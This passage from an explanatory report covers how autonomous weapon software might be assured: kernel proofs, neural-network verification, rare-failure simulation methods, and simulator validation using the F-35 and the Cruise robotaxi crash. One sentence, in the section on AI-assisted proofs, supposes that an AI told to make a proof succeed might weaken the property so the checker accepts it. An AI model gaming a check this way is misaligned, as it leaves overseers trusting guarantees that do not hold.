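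This invariant would not prevent the planted fault, because the operator had switched on autonomous mode before the battery fired on the friendly fighter. A more useful property would be that the software always waits at least as long as a correction takes to arrive. The wait depends on the jamming and the correction time depends on the data link, so there are only 16 combinations to check. If someone thought to specify this property, a checker would quickly report that heavy jamming with a degraded link violates it.

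### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

The small proof assumes that no other software can arm the launcher. In a real weapon, a bug or an intruder elsewhere in the computer could make that assumption false. DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) worked on this problem using Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself.

In 2013, a "red team" of professional hackers hired by DARPA broke into the original version of the helicopter so thoroughly that they could have crashed it or sent it anywhere, Klein, Andronick and colleagues report in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Researchers in DARPA's programme began with a hobbyist's quadcopter and used formal methods to rewrite about 80,000 of its 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA (2025). On the helicopter, Boeing's own engineers did most of the work. They split the software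 of its mission computer, which handles communication and navigation, into isolated parts, only some of which had proofs.

| Part of the mission computer | Reason to trust it |
|---|---|
| Kernel, the core of the operating system | Proof that its code matches its specification and keeps the other parts isolated |
| Boundaries between the parts | A tool generates them along with a proof, though the proof covers only a model of the start-up program |
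| Communication, encryption and mission management | A programming language designed to prevent crashes, but no proof of correct behaviour |
| Network software | Careful programming in ordinary C |
| Camera and Wi-Fi | None, because the engineers expected weaknesses here |

The seL4 kernel stops any part of the system from changing data or gaining powers that the design does not allow. The designers argued informally from this that only authenticated commands could reach the computer that flies the helicopter, but nobody produced a machine-checked proof of the whole system.

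In February 2017 the red team attacked the new version in flight, with two test pilots on board, according to DARPA. The team had all the code and documentation, access to external communications, and full control of the camera's part of the computer. The attack used rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance, and it compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight.

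The result is impressive because the attackers started with far more than a real enemy would normally have. Still, a failed attack is a kind of test, and it shows only that this team did not find a way through. The attack also tested who could give commands, not whether the commands were right. Klein and colleagues treated basic radio jamming as out of scope when they described the quadcopter's similar design, and the battery's fault depends on jamming.

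A follow-on project has the same limit. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran existing, unmodified mission software for a group of drones on seL4, in a simulation that included real hardware. The kernel controlled what the software could read and send. This protection is useful, but it isn't evidence that the software makes good decisions.

### What the kernel proof cost

Designing and writing seL4 took two person-years, according to Klein and colleagues. The proofs, which cover 8,700 lines of C, took 18 more. Pistachio, a similar kernel without proofs, took six person-years, so seL4 took about 3.3 times as much work. A chart by Heiser (2020) seems to put seL4 at about $400 a line, compared with $100 to $150 for Pistachio and $1,000 for INTEGRITY, a commercial kernel. Both sets of figures come from people who built seL4, but even on their figures the proofs took nine times as much work as the design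 and code.

If proof effort grew in proportion to code size, proofs for the F-35's 20 million lines would take about 41,000 person-years. The HACMS approach avoids this by proving a small kernel once and using it to contain everything else. The approach suits systems whose important property follows from which parts can communicate, and Klein and colleagues say a new system of this kind needs only weeks of proof work. The battery's two-second wait is a different kind of problem, because the parts communicate exactly as the design intends.

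Even the kernel's proof has gaps. *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019), a set of slides on seL4, lists unverified start-up code, a simplified model of the memory hardware, and possible information leaks through the timing of operations. Researchers have closed other gaps. *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* reports that the proof now extends to the machine code for one type of 64-bit processor, so it no longer depends on the C compiler being correct. An assessor should check which version and processor a proof covers, since a weapon may use a different one.

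### Verifying a collision-avoidance network

Developers can also prove properties of some neural networks. Many networks use neurons called ReLUs, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Suppose a tiny network feeds a number x to one ReLU and −x to another, then adds their outputs. Developers can prove that the sum never exceeds 1 when x is between −1 and 1 by checking two cases. The sum is x if x is positive or zero, and −x if x is negative. Neither can exceed 1 in that range, so the proof covers all of the infinitely many inputs between −1 and 1.

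With n ReLUs there can be up to 2^n cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues faced this problem in *Reluplex* (2017) with an early version of ACAS Xu, an experimental system that tells uncrewed aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had replaced a table of more than two gigabytes with 45 networks that needed less than three megabytes. Each network had 300 ReLUs, took five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and its speed, and advised a weak or strong turn left or right, or no turn. Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these tests could not rule out a bad answer between the tested points.

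Each ReLU has two cases, so 300 of them give about 2 × 10^90 combinations in principle. The Reluplex program split a ReLU into cases only when it had to. It still took a long time, although it often had to split only about a tenth of the ReLUs before each of the rest could be in only one state.

| Property | Result | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| A distant, much slower aircraft never pushes the score for "no turn" past a set limit | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 4.6 days |
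| The network never advises "no turn" when another aircraft is directly ahead (first of two versions) | Proved for all 42 networks tried | 7.8 hours |
| The network advises a strong right turn when an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | Proved for the one network tried | 5.4 hours |
| With a large vertical separation and earlier advice to turn weakly left, the network repeats it or advises no turn | False for the one network tried | 11.1 hours |

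The last result revealed a real disagreement between the network and the original table. Simulations had also shown it, and the developers planned to retrain the network. Another property failed on 35 networks, but the researchers judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The property was too strict, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. A proof tool can find an error in the requirement as easily as one in the software, and a person has to decide which.

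### What sizes are feasible now

Verification tools have become much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems. The limit was 116 seconds per problem, so each tool took at most six hours in total. Reluplex took about ten days on a slightly smaller set, not counting the runs that timed out. A tool solves a problem by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. The table shows the best tool's result on three sets of problems. A network's parameters are mostly its weights.

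| Task | Parameters in each network | Inputs | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Generating a camera image and estimating the distance to a vehicle in it | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 20 of 21 |
| Labelling small photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |

The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to whether a network can be verified. A tool can sometimes verify a very large network with five inputs but fail on a smaller one that takes a whole photograph. The properties checked for photographs are also modest, typically that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular image will change its label.

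Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it may then be less accurate. On a standard set of small photographs, one such network labelled 57% correctly. A tool could prove for only 35% of all the photographs that the label would stay correct if each pixel changed by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. A weapon's developers might accept some loss of accuracy for a guarantee, but probably not a loss this large.

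The tools also make mistakes. The winner had one incorrect result, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94, a count that includes missing counterexamples. The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they may not notice a false claim of proof unless another tool finds a counterexample. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that its results were therefore not fully guaranteed. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check, and an assessor could reasonably ask for the same.

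### Whether AI can make proofs cheaper

Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, is an early sign that AI can reduce the work involved in verification. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It scored 2,279 points to the winner's 2,344 on the main set of problems, with no incorrect results recorded. This shows that AI can help a small team build a competitive verifier quickly, but not that AI can prove a weapon's software correct.

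If AI did become good at that task, it could save a lot of labor, because 18 of seL4's 20 person-years went into proofs. A separate checker can verify every step of a proof, whoever wrote it, so the assessor would not have to trust the AI. It could also become practical for developers to prove the same properties again after each software update, whereas a series of 30,000 failure-free tests would have to restart. But people would still have to read the properties closely, because an AI told to make a proof succeed might weaken the property, and the checker would accept the result.

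### Why "friendly aircraft" is hard to define

The main problem for the invented battery is stating the property to be proved, and making proofs easier to produce would not solve it. The developers want to prove that the battery never fires on a friendly aircraft. The software receives radar tracks, identification replies and images, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the combinations that come from friendly aircraft. A friendly fighter with a broken transponder may produce the same sensor readings as a hostile one.

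They could prove something narrower, such as that the battery never fires on a track the software has matched to a valid identification reply. With the planted fault, the software discards the fighter's reply before the firing decision, so this proof may be correct even though the invented battery would still shoot down the fighter.

ACAS Xu was easier because its designers could express "directly ahead" as ranges of distance and angle. For images, researchers can start from one that a person has labelled, but a proof about tiny changes to a side-on photograph of an aircraft does not cover the same aircraft seen head-on at night. Some of the competition's problems use a second network to generate the images, so that a tool can check every image the generator produces for a range of distances. This proof covers more, but it still leaves out anything the generator never produces, which might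 include an aircraft releasing flares.

### Why two proofs may not add up to one

A proof about one system also rests on assumptions about its surroundings, which another system can break. Suppose the invented battery's memory holds eight identification replies, and the battery sends at most six questions before it looks up the reply it needs. If it receives replies only to its own questions, its developers can prove that the needed reply will still be in memory. The same proof works for an identical battery. But if the two operate side by side, each may also receive replies to the other's questions. Each could then receive up to 12 replies in that time, enough to push out the one it needs. Both proofs are still valid, but they no longer apply because the batteries don't receive replies only to their own questions.

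To prove that the pair is safe, the developers would have to show that each battery's behaviour satisfies the assumptions in the other's proof. Klein and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty within a single computer. When a property depends on several trusted parts, engineers also have to reason about how those parts interact. Reasoning about simultaneous events is one of the main technical challenges.

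Proofs do make their assumptions explicit, so engineers can test them. For example, anyone who knows transponders could challenge the assumption that "only replies to our own questions arrive." An assessor should therefore ask for the list of assumptions behind each proof, and for evidence that each one will hold where the weapon will be used.

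## Searching for rare failures in simulation

Nobody can write a formula that picks out friendly aircraft from radar tracks and identification replies, but the builders of a simulator create every aircraft in it and know which are friendly, so a computer can count the wrongful launches. But most simulated engagements end correctly, and a rare fault may appear only after millions of them. Engineers have developed several ways to find such faults sooner.

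### What random simulation costs

In the simplest method, testers draw each run's conditions at random from the operational profile and divide the number of wrongful launches by the number of runs. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, derives the cost. If the true probability is p and the testers make N runs, the typical error of their estimate, as a fraction of p, is

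e ≈ 1/√(Np), so N ≈ 1/(p e²).

Measuring a failure rate to within 10% therefore requires about 100 observed failures, however rare the failures are. If the five conditions behind the invented battery's planted fault were independent, the fault would appear in about 3 decisions in 10 million, and measuring that rate to within 10% would require 320 million runs. At one second each, those runs would take one computer ten years. Under the developers' profile, in which the fault appears once in 50,000 decisions, the testers would need 5 million runs, which would take about two months.

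The number of conditions does not appear in the formula, so 2,000 conditions require no more runs than 20. Zuev also calls the method very robust, and engineers often use it to check the results of more advanced methods. It is fast enough for the developers' claim, because 30,000 one-second runs take a little over eight hours. The more advanced methods are useful when the permitted failure rate is much lower, when each run is slow, or when testers want to find a fault and not just put an upper limit on how often it could occur. Runs can be slow because they simulate days of clock drift or render realistic camera images.

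### Importance sampling

Testers can make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in reality, then correct for having done so. This is importance sampling. Each run x that ends in failure gets a weight, P(x)/Q(x), where P(x) is the probability of its conditions in the operational profile and Q(x) is their probability in the altered sampling. The estimate is

p ≈ (sum of the weights of the failed runs) ÷ N.

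Suppose each of the battery's five conditions independently occurs in 5% of real decisions, and the testers raise each to 50%. All five then coincide in one run out of 32. The testers weight each wrongful launch by (0.05/0.5)^5, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying 1/32 by this weight gives the correct rate of about 3 in 10 million. The testers need only about 3,100 runs to estimate it with a 10% error.

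That calculation assumes they already know which five conditions matter. If they don't, they might raise the probability of the worst value for all 20 conditions. Doing this for the 15 conditions that don't affect the fault makes the weights vary widely from run to run, which makes the estimate less precise.

| Sampling for the invented battery (independent conditions, each bad value at 5%) | Runs for a 10% error |
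|---|---|
| Operational profile | 320 million |
| Five relevant conditions raised to 50% | 3,100 |
| All 20 conditions raised to 50% | about 23 million |
| All 20 conditions raised to 25% | about 1.9 million |

Knowing the right conditions makes the method 100,000 times faster than random simulation. Without that knowledge, it is 14 to 170 times faster in this example, and a gentle change works better than a drastic one.

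The gain also depends on how rare the failure was to begin with. Under the developers' profile, the same 3,100 runs would replace 5 million, a gain of about 1,600 times instead of 100,000, with the same method and software. Published speed-ups are therefore hard to compare.

Testers can reuse the same runs for a different enemy. If the new enemy jams ten times as often, testers multiply the weight of each heavily jammed run by ten and get the new failure rate without running new simulations. This helps with weapons, whose operational profile is mostly guesswork, but testers still need some profile to calculate the weights. *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) points out that classical importance sampling needs an explicit model of how likely each case is, and that people testing autonomous systems rarely have one.

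A worse problem arises if the altered sampling makes some of the failures rarer. Suppose the battery has a second fault that appears once in 100,000 real decisions, but only when all five conditions are harmless. This fault causes about 30 times as many wrongful launches as the first. Raising the probability of each of the five conditions to 50% makes the second fault about 25 times rarer in the simulator, so 3,100 runs would almost certainly miss it, and the testers would report a precise estimate that was far too low. If the fault appeared once, that run's weight would be about 25, and the estimate would jump to roughly 1 in 125. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to harmful outputs from language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that it can make the estimate collapse even though the testers are seeing more failures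 than before.

The usual error bars don't reveal the problem, because testers calculate them from the weights they happened to see. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee that holds for a limited number of runs. An assessor given an importance-sampling estimate should ask for such a guarantee, or for a random simulation large enough to check the estimate at a less rare level of danger.

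### Letting a program choose the conditions

Testers can have a program learn which conditions to make more common. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, did this for driverless cars with the cross-entropy method:

1. Run a few thousand simulations.
2. Pick out the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1%.
3. Change the sampling so that conditions like theirs become more common.
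4. Repeat, then estimate the failure rate with weights as before.

Their simulator reproduced about two kilometres of a Californian highway. The car under test drove among five others, whose behaviour the researchers had modelled on recordings of real traffic. They measured the danger of each run by its shortest time to collision. The program could adjust roughly 500 variables, and it learned to box in the test car and to speed up the cars behind it by about 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random simulation.

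This comparison omits the runs used for learning. For the first of two driving programs, learning took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs, five times the 100,000 runs used for the estimate. At the rarest level of danger in that experiment, random simulation with the same total number of runs would have been about twice as precise. For the second program, which steered by camera images, the researchers reused their settings and needed only 20,000 runs for learning, so a gain remained. A weapons programme should count every run, including those used to tune the search.

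In 2023 Shuo Feng and colleagues reported much larger gains, of 1,000 to 100,000 times. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) describes how they tested a real car on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by cars that existed only in its computer. The team had trained the virtual drivers to make dangerous manoeuvres by removing the long stretches of ordinary driving from the training data and keeping only the moments that demanded action, such as another driver running a red light. According to the university, the method cuts the test miles needed by 99.99%, a factor of 10,000.

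These are the developers' own figures, but they are plausible because most of an ordinary drive contains no information about crashes. The same may be true of a battery watching an empty sky. It is less true of the invented battery's engagement decisions, because counting decisions instead of time already leaves out the quiet hours.

### Subset simulation

Testers can also reach a rare event through a chain of less rare ones. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1 in 1,024, but the probability of each further head is one half. If testers can estimate the probability of each step separately, they can multiply these estimates to get the probability of the rare event.

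Zuev explains how subset simulation finds the steps automatically. Testers make 1,000 random runs and rank them by how close they came to failure. They keep the closest 100, which sets a threshold that a run has a 10% chance of passing. They then make small random changes to the conditions in those 100 runs, rejecting any change that takes a run back below the threshold, until they have 1,000 runs beyond it. They rank these, keep the closest 100 again, and continue until at least a tenth of the runs fail. After L thresholds,

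p ≈ 0.1^L × (share of the last 1,000 runs that fail).

In Zuev's example, estimating a failure probability of 1 in 10 billion took nine thresholds and 9,100 runs. The estimate was 1.58 in 10 billion, which is 58% too high. Random simulation would need about 30 billion runs to achieve even that accuracy. But the example was easy because the system failed when the sum of two random numbers exceeded a limit, so every increase in the sum brought it closer to failure.

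Real systems can fail in several unrelated ways, but the 100 runs that testers keep may all be heading towards the same failure. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines subset simulation with importance sampling to handle separate failure regions. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) applies the chain to failures that develop over time in communication networks, so that testers don't have to simulate the whole path to a failure each time. For the invented battery, testers could save the simulator's state once the clocks had drifted apart and start many different engagements from there.

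### Adaptive stress testing

Sometimes testers want to know the most likely way for a system to fail, more than how often it fails. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a method that finds it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Here the program acts as the system's opponent. At each moment in the simulation it chooses the disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a turn by another aircraft, and collects a score:

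- at each step, log P(x), the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it chose;
- at the end, a fixed reward if the system failed;
- at the end, −d if the system did not fail, where d measures how far it was from failing.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely sequence of disturbances gets the highest score. Without the logarithms, the program could get the highest score with absurd scenarios, because almost any car will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment.

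Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. It belongs to the same family as the ACAS Xu networks for uncrewed aircraft. The US aviation regulator supplied the prototypes as compiled software whose internal state the researchers couldn't see. The researchers counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft were less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically. The search program chose how the simulated pilots flew when ACAS X gave them no instructions. Each pilot obeyed the first instruction five seconds after receiving it.

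| Encounters searched | Simulations per search | Searches that found a near collision |
|---|---|---|
| 100 with two aircraft | 2,000 | 18 |
| 100 with three aircraft | 1,000 | 25 |

In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

The program chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near collisions, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In nearly 6 million random simulations from another study, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in fewer than 2 out of 10,000 encounters. The 82 searches that found no near collision don't show that those encounters were safe. Lee and colleagues say that when a search finds nothing, nobody can tell whether no failure was possible or the program missed it.

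The searches were more useful for showing how near collisions happened than for counting them. Near collisions rarely had a single cause. In one, two aircraft passed through the same altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the pilot started climbing from below the other aircraft instead of above it. The two were also turning towards each other, which left less time to recover.

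The three-aircraft searches found a fault that could not appear with only two. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them go around it. In some rare encounters, all three aircraft got conflicting messages and received the same instruction, and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. The result is still good evidence for the method, because the program found an interaction between identical systems that nobody had described to it beforehand, although it could do so only because the researchers had put a third aircraft in the simulator.

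Lee and colleagues also ran two versions of the simulator side by side and rewarded the program when ACAS X failed but TCAS, the older system, did not. In 2,700 encounters, they found near collisions from 10 starting positions. When they reversed the roles of the two systems, they found them from 22. This technique would be particularly useful after a software update. If the invented battery's testers had compared its software before and after the update that let it skip radar sweeps, the search would have concentrated on engagements in which only the new version fired on a friendly aircraft.

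The method has since spread to flight management systems, driverless cars and language models, according to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports its first use on a commercial self-driving truck system, alongside a newer method that generates failures with a diffusion model, a type of network often used to create images. Both methods found failures where random simulation found none. This matters because most earlier demonstrations used simple academic driving programs, which are easier to break. The researchers also looked for patterns of sensor noise that the failures had in common, which could help engineers fix an underlying cause instead of a single scenario.

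None of these systems is a weapon, and the method would have to change to test one. The score favours disturbances that are likely in ordinary use, but an enemy chooses the jamming and the tactics. The battery's testers should remove the penalty for unlikely disturbances from anything the enemy controls and keep it for the weather, the crew and the clocks. Otherwise the search would tend to ignore an attack because nobody had tried it yet.

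### What each method can tell an assessor

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. It cannot support the developers' claim, because that failure may account for only a small part of the total probability of failure. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) adds that such searches tend to converge on one failure and leave the others unexplored. Testers can partly compensate by repairing each fault they find and searching again.

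Importance sampling and subset simulation estimate the probability of failure, so in principle they could replace the 30,000 failure-free tests. In practice there is little reason to use them for this, since 30,000 random simulations are feasible and their result does not depend on how well someone chose the altered sampling or the measure of closeness to failure. The two methods become more attractive for the commander's stricter limit, which requires 1.1 million random runs.

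### When a run gives no warning

All the searches need a way to tell which of two harmless runs came closer to failure. This is easy for aircraft, because the distance between them shrinks steadily before a collision. Lee and colleagues note that a good measure of distance can greatly speed up the search, but testers without one can substitute a fixed penalty. DiffTilt's proof that its search makes failures more common also assumes that its scores rank the runs correctly.

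The invented battery gives no such signal, because it holds fire when four of the planted fault's five conditions are met, just as it does when none are. In subset simulation, all 1,000 runs would tie, so the testers could not pick the closest 100 to keep. Similarly, the cross-entropy method could not identify the worst 1% of runs.

Adaptive stress testing could do worse than random simulation. Suppose the fixed penalty is 1,000 and each of the five conditions independently has a 5% chance. A run with none of them scores about −1,000.3, while a run with four of them scores about −1,012.0 because its conditions are less likely. Until the program happens to cause a wrongful launch, it therefore learns from its scores to avoid the conditions it needs. A five-way covering array would include the combination of all five conditions in roughly 6,000 tests without needing any feedback from earlier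 runs.

Testers can restore the signal by looking inside the software. For example, they could record a margin, how long the battery waits for a correction minus how long the correction takes.

| Jamming | Data link | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| none | full | 5 seconds |
| none | degraded | 2 seconds |
| heavy | full | 1 second |
| heavy | degraded | −2 seconds |

A search that tried to reduce this margin would quickly find the dangerous pair. The difference between the two clocks could likewise guide the search towards a long time since restart. But somebody has to decide to record these quantities, and people who have already done a hazard analysis are the most likely to think of them.

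A badly chosen signal can also make the search miss the fault. If testers assumed that a worse data link is always more dangerous and rewarded the program for degrading it, the program would soon learn to cut the link completely. With no link, the battery hands the decision to its operator, so the wrongful launch can't happen. O'Kelly and colleagues saw a milder effect of this kind when they measured time to collision from the centre of the car. This made sideswipes score as more dangerous than front or rear collisions, so their searches produced many sideswipes.

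Developers could also use a language model to write scenarios that might include conditions they had forgotten, perhaps a second battery. Such scenarios have no known probability, so testers could use them to look for faults but not to estimate a failure rate. Someone would still have to build whatever a scenario required into the simulator. As long as the simulator contains only one battery, none of these methods can find the variant of the fault that needs an identical battery nearby, however many runs the testers make.

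## Checking whether the simulation can be believed

Leaving a second battery out of the simulator may be an important omission even if an army seldom puts identical batteries side by side. The developers' limit of 1 in 10,000 is so low that the few cases a simulator leaves out can matter more than all the cases it includes.

### Why more runs don't help

Let q be the share of real engagement decisions that happen under conditions missing from the simulator. The invented battery's error rate in use is then

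p = (1 − q) × p_in + q × p_out,

where p_in is its error rate under the simulated conditions and p_out is its error rate under the missing ones. Suppose that q is 1% and that one in 100 of those decisions goes wrong. Then q × p_out is 1 in 10,000, which uses up the whole allowance before anyone counts a simulated failure.

Simulated runs provide evidence only about p_in. The table shows what happens to the total if every run is clean.

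| Clean simulated runs | 95% upper limit on p_in | Upper limit on p, if the missing conditions add 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 | 1.10 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 0.01 in 10,000 | 1.01 in 10,000 |

The last column approaches 1 in 10,000 but never goes below it, and faster search methods cannot change that.

An assessor cannot get p_out from the test results, so they have to ask how high it could be while keeping the overall error rate below 1 in 10,000. If the battery were perfect in the simulator and 10% of real decisions fell outside what the simulator covers, it would have to go wrong in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those decisions. If 0.1% fell outside, it could go wrong in almost 1 in 10. An assessor can ignore p_out only if fewer than 1 in 10,000 decisions fall outside.

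Developers can estimate q without firing anything by recording engagements during exercises and checking how many of them the simulator could have produced. If it could have produced all of 300 independent recordings, the 3/n rule would support an upper limit of 1% on q. But the exercises would have to resemble war, and someone would have to recognise any condition the simulator lacks. An analyst who only checked the recordings against the developers' 20 conditions would miss a neighbouring battery, because it isn't one of them.

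### Comparing the simulator with the weapon

A simulator can also include a condition and get its effects wrong. Suppose the developers' simulator sets both of the battery's internal clocks from the computer it runs on, so the clocks never drift apart. Testers could set "time since restart" to "long" and run a covering array that includes all five of the planted fault's conditions, but the battery would hold fire every time.

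Engineers look for such errors by validating the simulator, which means checking that it matches reality closely enough for its intended use. The battery's developers could do this as follows:

1. State what the simulator is for and which conditions it covers.
2. Decide in advance how much disagreement with reality is acceptable.
3. Run live trials under a sample of those conditions. Keep some of the results away from the people who adjust the simulator, since they can usually make it fit any trial they have seen.
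4. Recreate each trial in the simulator with the same inputs.
5. Measure the disagreement.
6. Repeat the comparison after any change to the weapon, the simulator or the expected enemy.

The fifth step depends on what the developers measure. The table shows invented results from 20 live trials, some of them after the battery had run for eight days.

| Quantity (invented) | Live battery | Simulator | Acceptable difference |
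|---|---|---|---|
| Time a correction takes over a degraded link | 4.0 s | 3.9 s | 0.3 s |
| Distance at which two radar tracks merge | 310 m | 300 m | 30 m |
| Gap between the two clocks after eight days | 0.9 s | 0 s | 0.1 s |
| Trials in which the battery wrongly fired | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | none |

The simulator agrees perfectly with the 20 trials on wrongful launches because the five conditions never coincided in those trials. A team that compared only the battery's decisions would have accepted the simulator. Measuring the clock reveals the error, but a team might not think to do it.

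Matching decisions are weak evidence in any case. If the battery and the simulator made the same decision in 300 independent live trials, they could still disagree in up to 1% of cases, and the developers allow only 1 in 10,000. Reducing the limit to that level would take 30,000 live trials, and the developers built the simulator to avoid running that many.

Engineers can more practically validate the simulator piece by piece. They can check the radar model against a real radar and the link model against a real link in far fewer trials, then argue that accurate parts make an accurate whole. This works well where they understand the physics, but it can miss the effect of one part on another, such as jamming that degrades the link, if nobody built that connection into the simulator. Developers should therefore use some of their scarce live trials to test combinations that involve several parts.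 A pairwise array would cover every pair of the battery's listed values in 37 trials.

### The F-35's simulator

The Pentagon's F-35 fighter shows how hard validation is for a real weapon. Formal operational testing began in 2018. On open-air ranges, groups of up to eight F-35s flew against equipment that imitated enemy air-defence radars. The test plan also required 64 trials against dense defences that used the latest enemy weapons. Those weapons were not available on the ranges, according to the 2021 edition of *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, an annual report from the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). The trials therefore had to take place in the Joint Simulation Environment (JSE), a set of networked cockpits at a naval air station in Maryland. The JSE combines a software model of the aircraft ("F-35 In-A-Box") with models of other aircraft, weapons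 and defences.

Lockheed Martin had started work on an earlier simulator, but in 2015 the F-35 programme office gave the job to a government team, which it expected to finish in 2017. The schedule then slipped by nearly a year every year for six years. DOT&E says the team underestimated the work needed to integrate such a complex simulator and get it accredited, which means officially approved as good enough for a stated use. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the programme office concluded in August 2020 that the simulator did not fully represent the F-35's capabilities, and ruled out further testing in it until the team had fixed it.

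The team validated the JSE by comparing its parts, and the whole, with data from F-35 flight tests. This method is sensible, but flight tests can only confirm how the simulated aircraft behaves in conditions that the test ranges can provide, and the Pentagon needed the JSE for conditions beyond those. The evidence for the simulator is therefore likely to be weakest for the trials it was built to run.

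Officials accredited the JSE "with limitations" on 1 September 2023, and pilots completed all 64 trials that month. The 2023 edition of DOT&E's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)* lists 11 trials of defence against aircraft, 22 of defence against cruise missiles and 31 that combined several kinds of attack. The simulator still had 65 known deficiencies, including some in its models of the F-35, the battlespace and the threats. DOT&E examined the measures taken to offset them and judged that the testing would be adequate. That may well be right, since many deficiencies would not affect a result, but an assessor would need to know which of the 65 could have changed the outcome of a trial.

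The 64 trials measured how well the F-35 performs its missions, and they can't support a claim about rare failures. Even if the trials had been independent and all had run without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 4.6% per trial.

By 2022 the formal decision to build the aircraft at full rate was more than ten years late, largely because of problems with the simulator, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter*. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 12 March 2024, about a month after DOT&E issued a classified report on the tests. But production had continued during the delay, and by the end of September 2023, the month of the trials, the American services' share had already reached 628 aircraft. If the simulator had revealed a serious fault in the aircraft, all 628 would have had it.

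Outsiders still can't judge what the trials showed. The watchdog group POGO obtained a redacted copy of the classified test report. Its *F-35 Testing Report Reveals Problems with Production Decisions* says the redactions hide the test report's overall conclusions. As of October 2024, staff for some members of the congressional armed services committees had not seen any version of the report.

Since then, the main difficulty has been keeping the simulator up to date. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, which covers the year to September 2025, says the next round of trials needs a new model of the aircraft to match software that first flew in December 2021. Engineers began integrating the model in August 2024 and planned to have it accredited in early fiscal 2027, about five years after the software first flew. The programme had a contract for only one further model after the following year's release,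 which DOT&E called "unacceptable". It recommended paying for a new model with every release of new capabilities. A simulator will always represent an older weapon if the programme updates the weapon's software faster than it can validate the matching model.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

Driverless-car companies run far more simulations than the JSE's pilots can. In February 2023 Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, reported in *One Million Driverless Miles* (2023) that it used data from its rides to create millions of variations on road scenes, and that it processed five petabytes of simulation data a day. On the night of 2 October that year, an empty Cruise car in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and dragged her along the road.

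*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for the woman and for a Nissan in the next lane could meet, but it does not consider a collision between them |
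| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, and afterwards detects her only intermittently |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane, where immediate braking would have avoided her |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour, and the software classifies this as a side impact |
| 1.8 | The car stops, then starts moving again about a twentieth of a second later |
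| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet |

The car moved again because of a rule about what to do after a collision. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software made the car either stay put or pull over out of traffic, depending on factors such as the point of impact. Pulling over after a side impact is often sensible, and Cruise had faced heavy criticism for cars that blocked streets. But the woman was low and close to the car, partly hidden from its laser sensors, so the software misjudged the impact and pulled the car over when it should have stayed put. A mapping error also contributed. The investigators identified no hardware or software failure. Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already dragging her.

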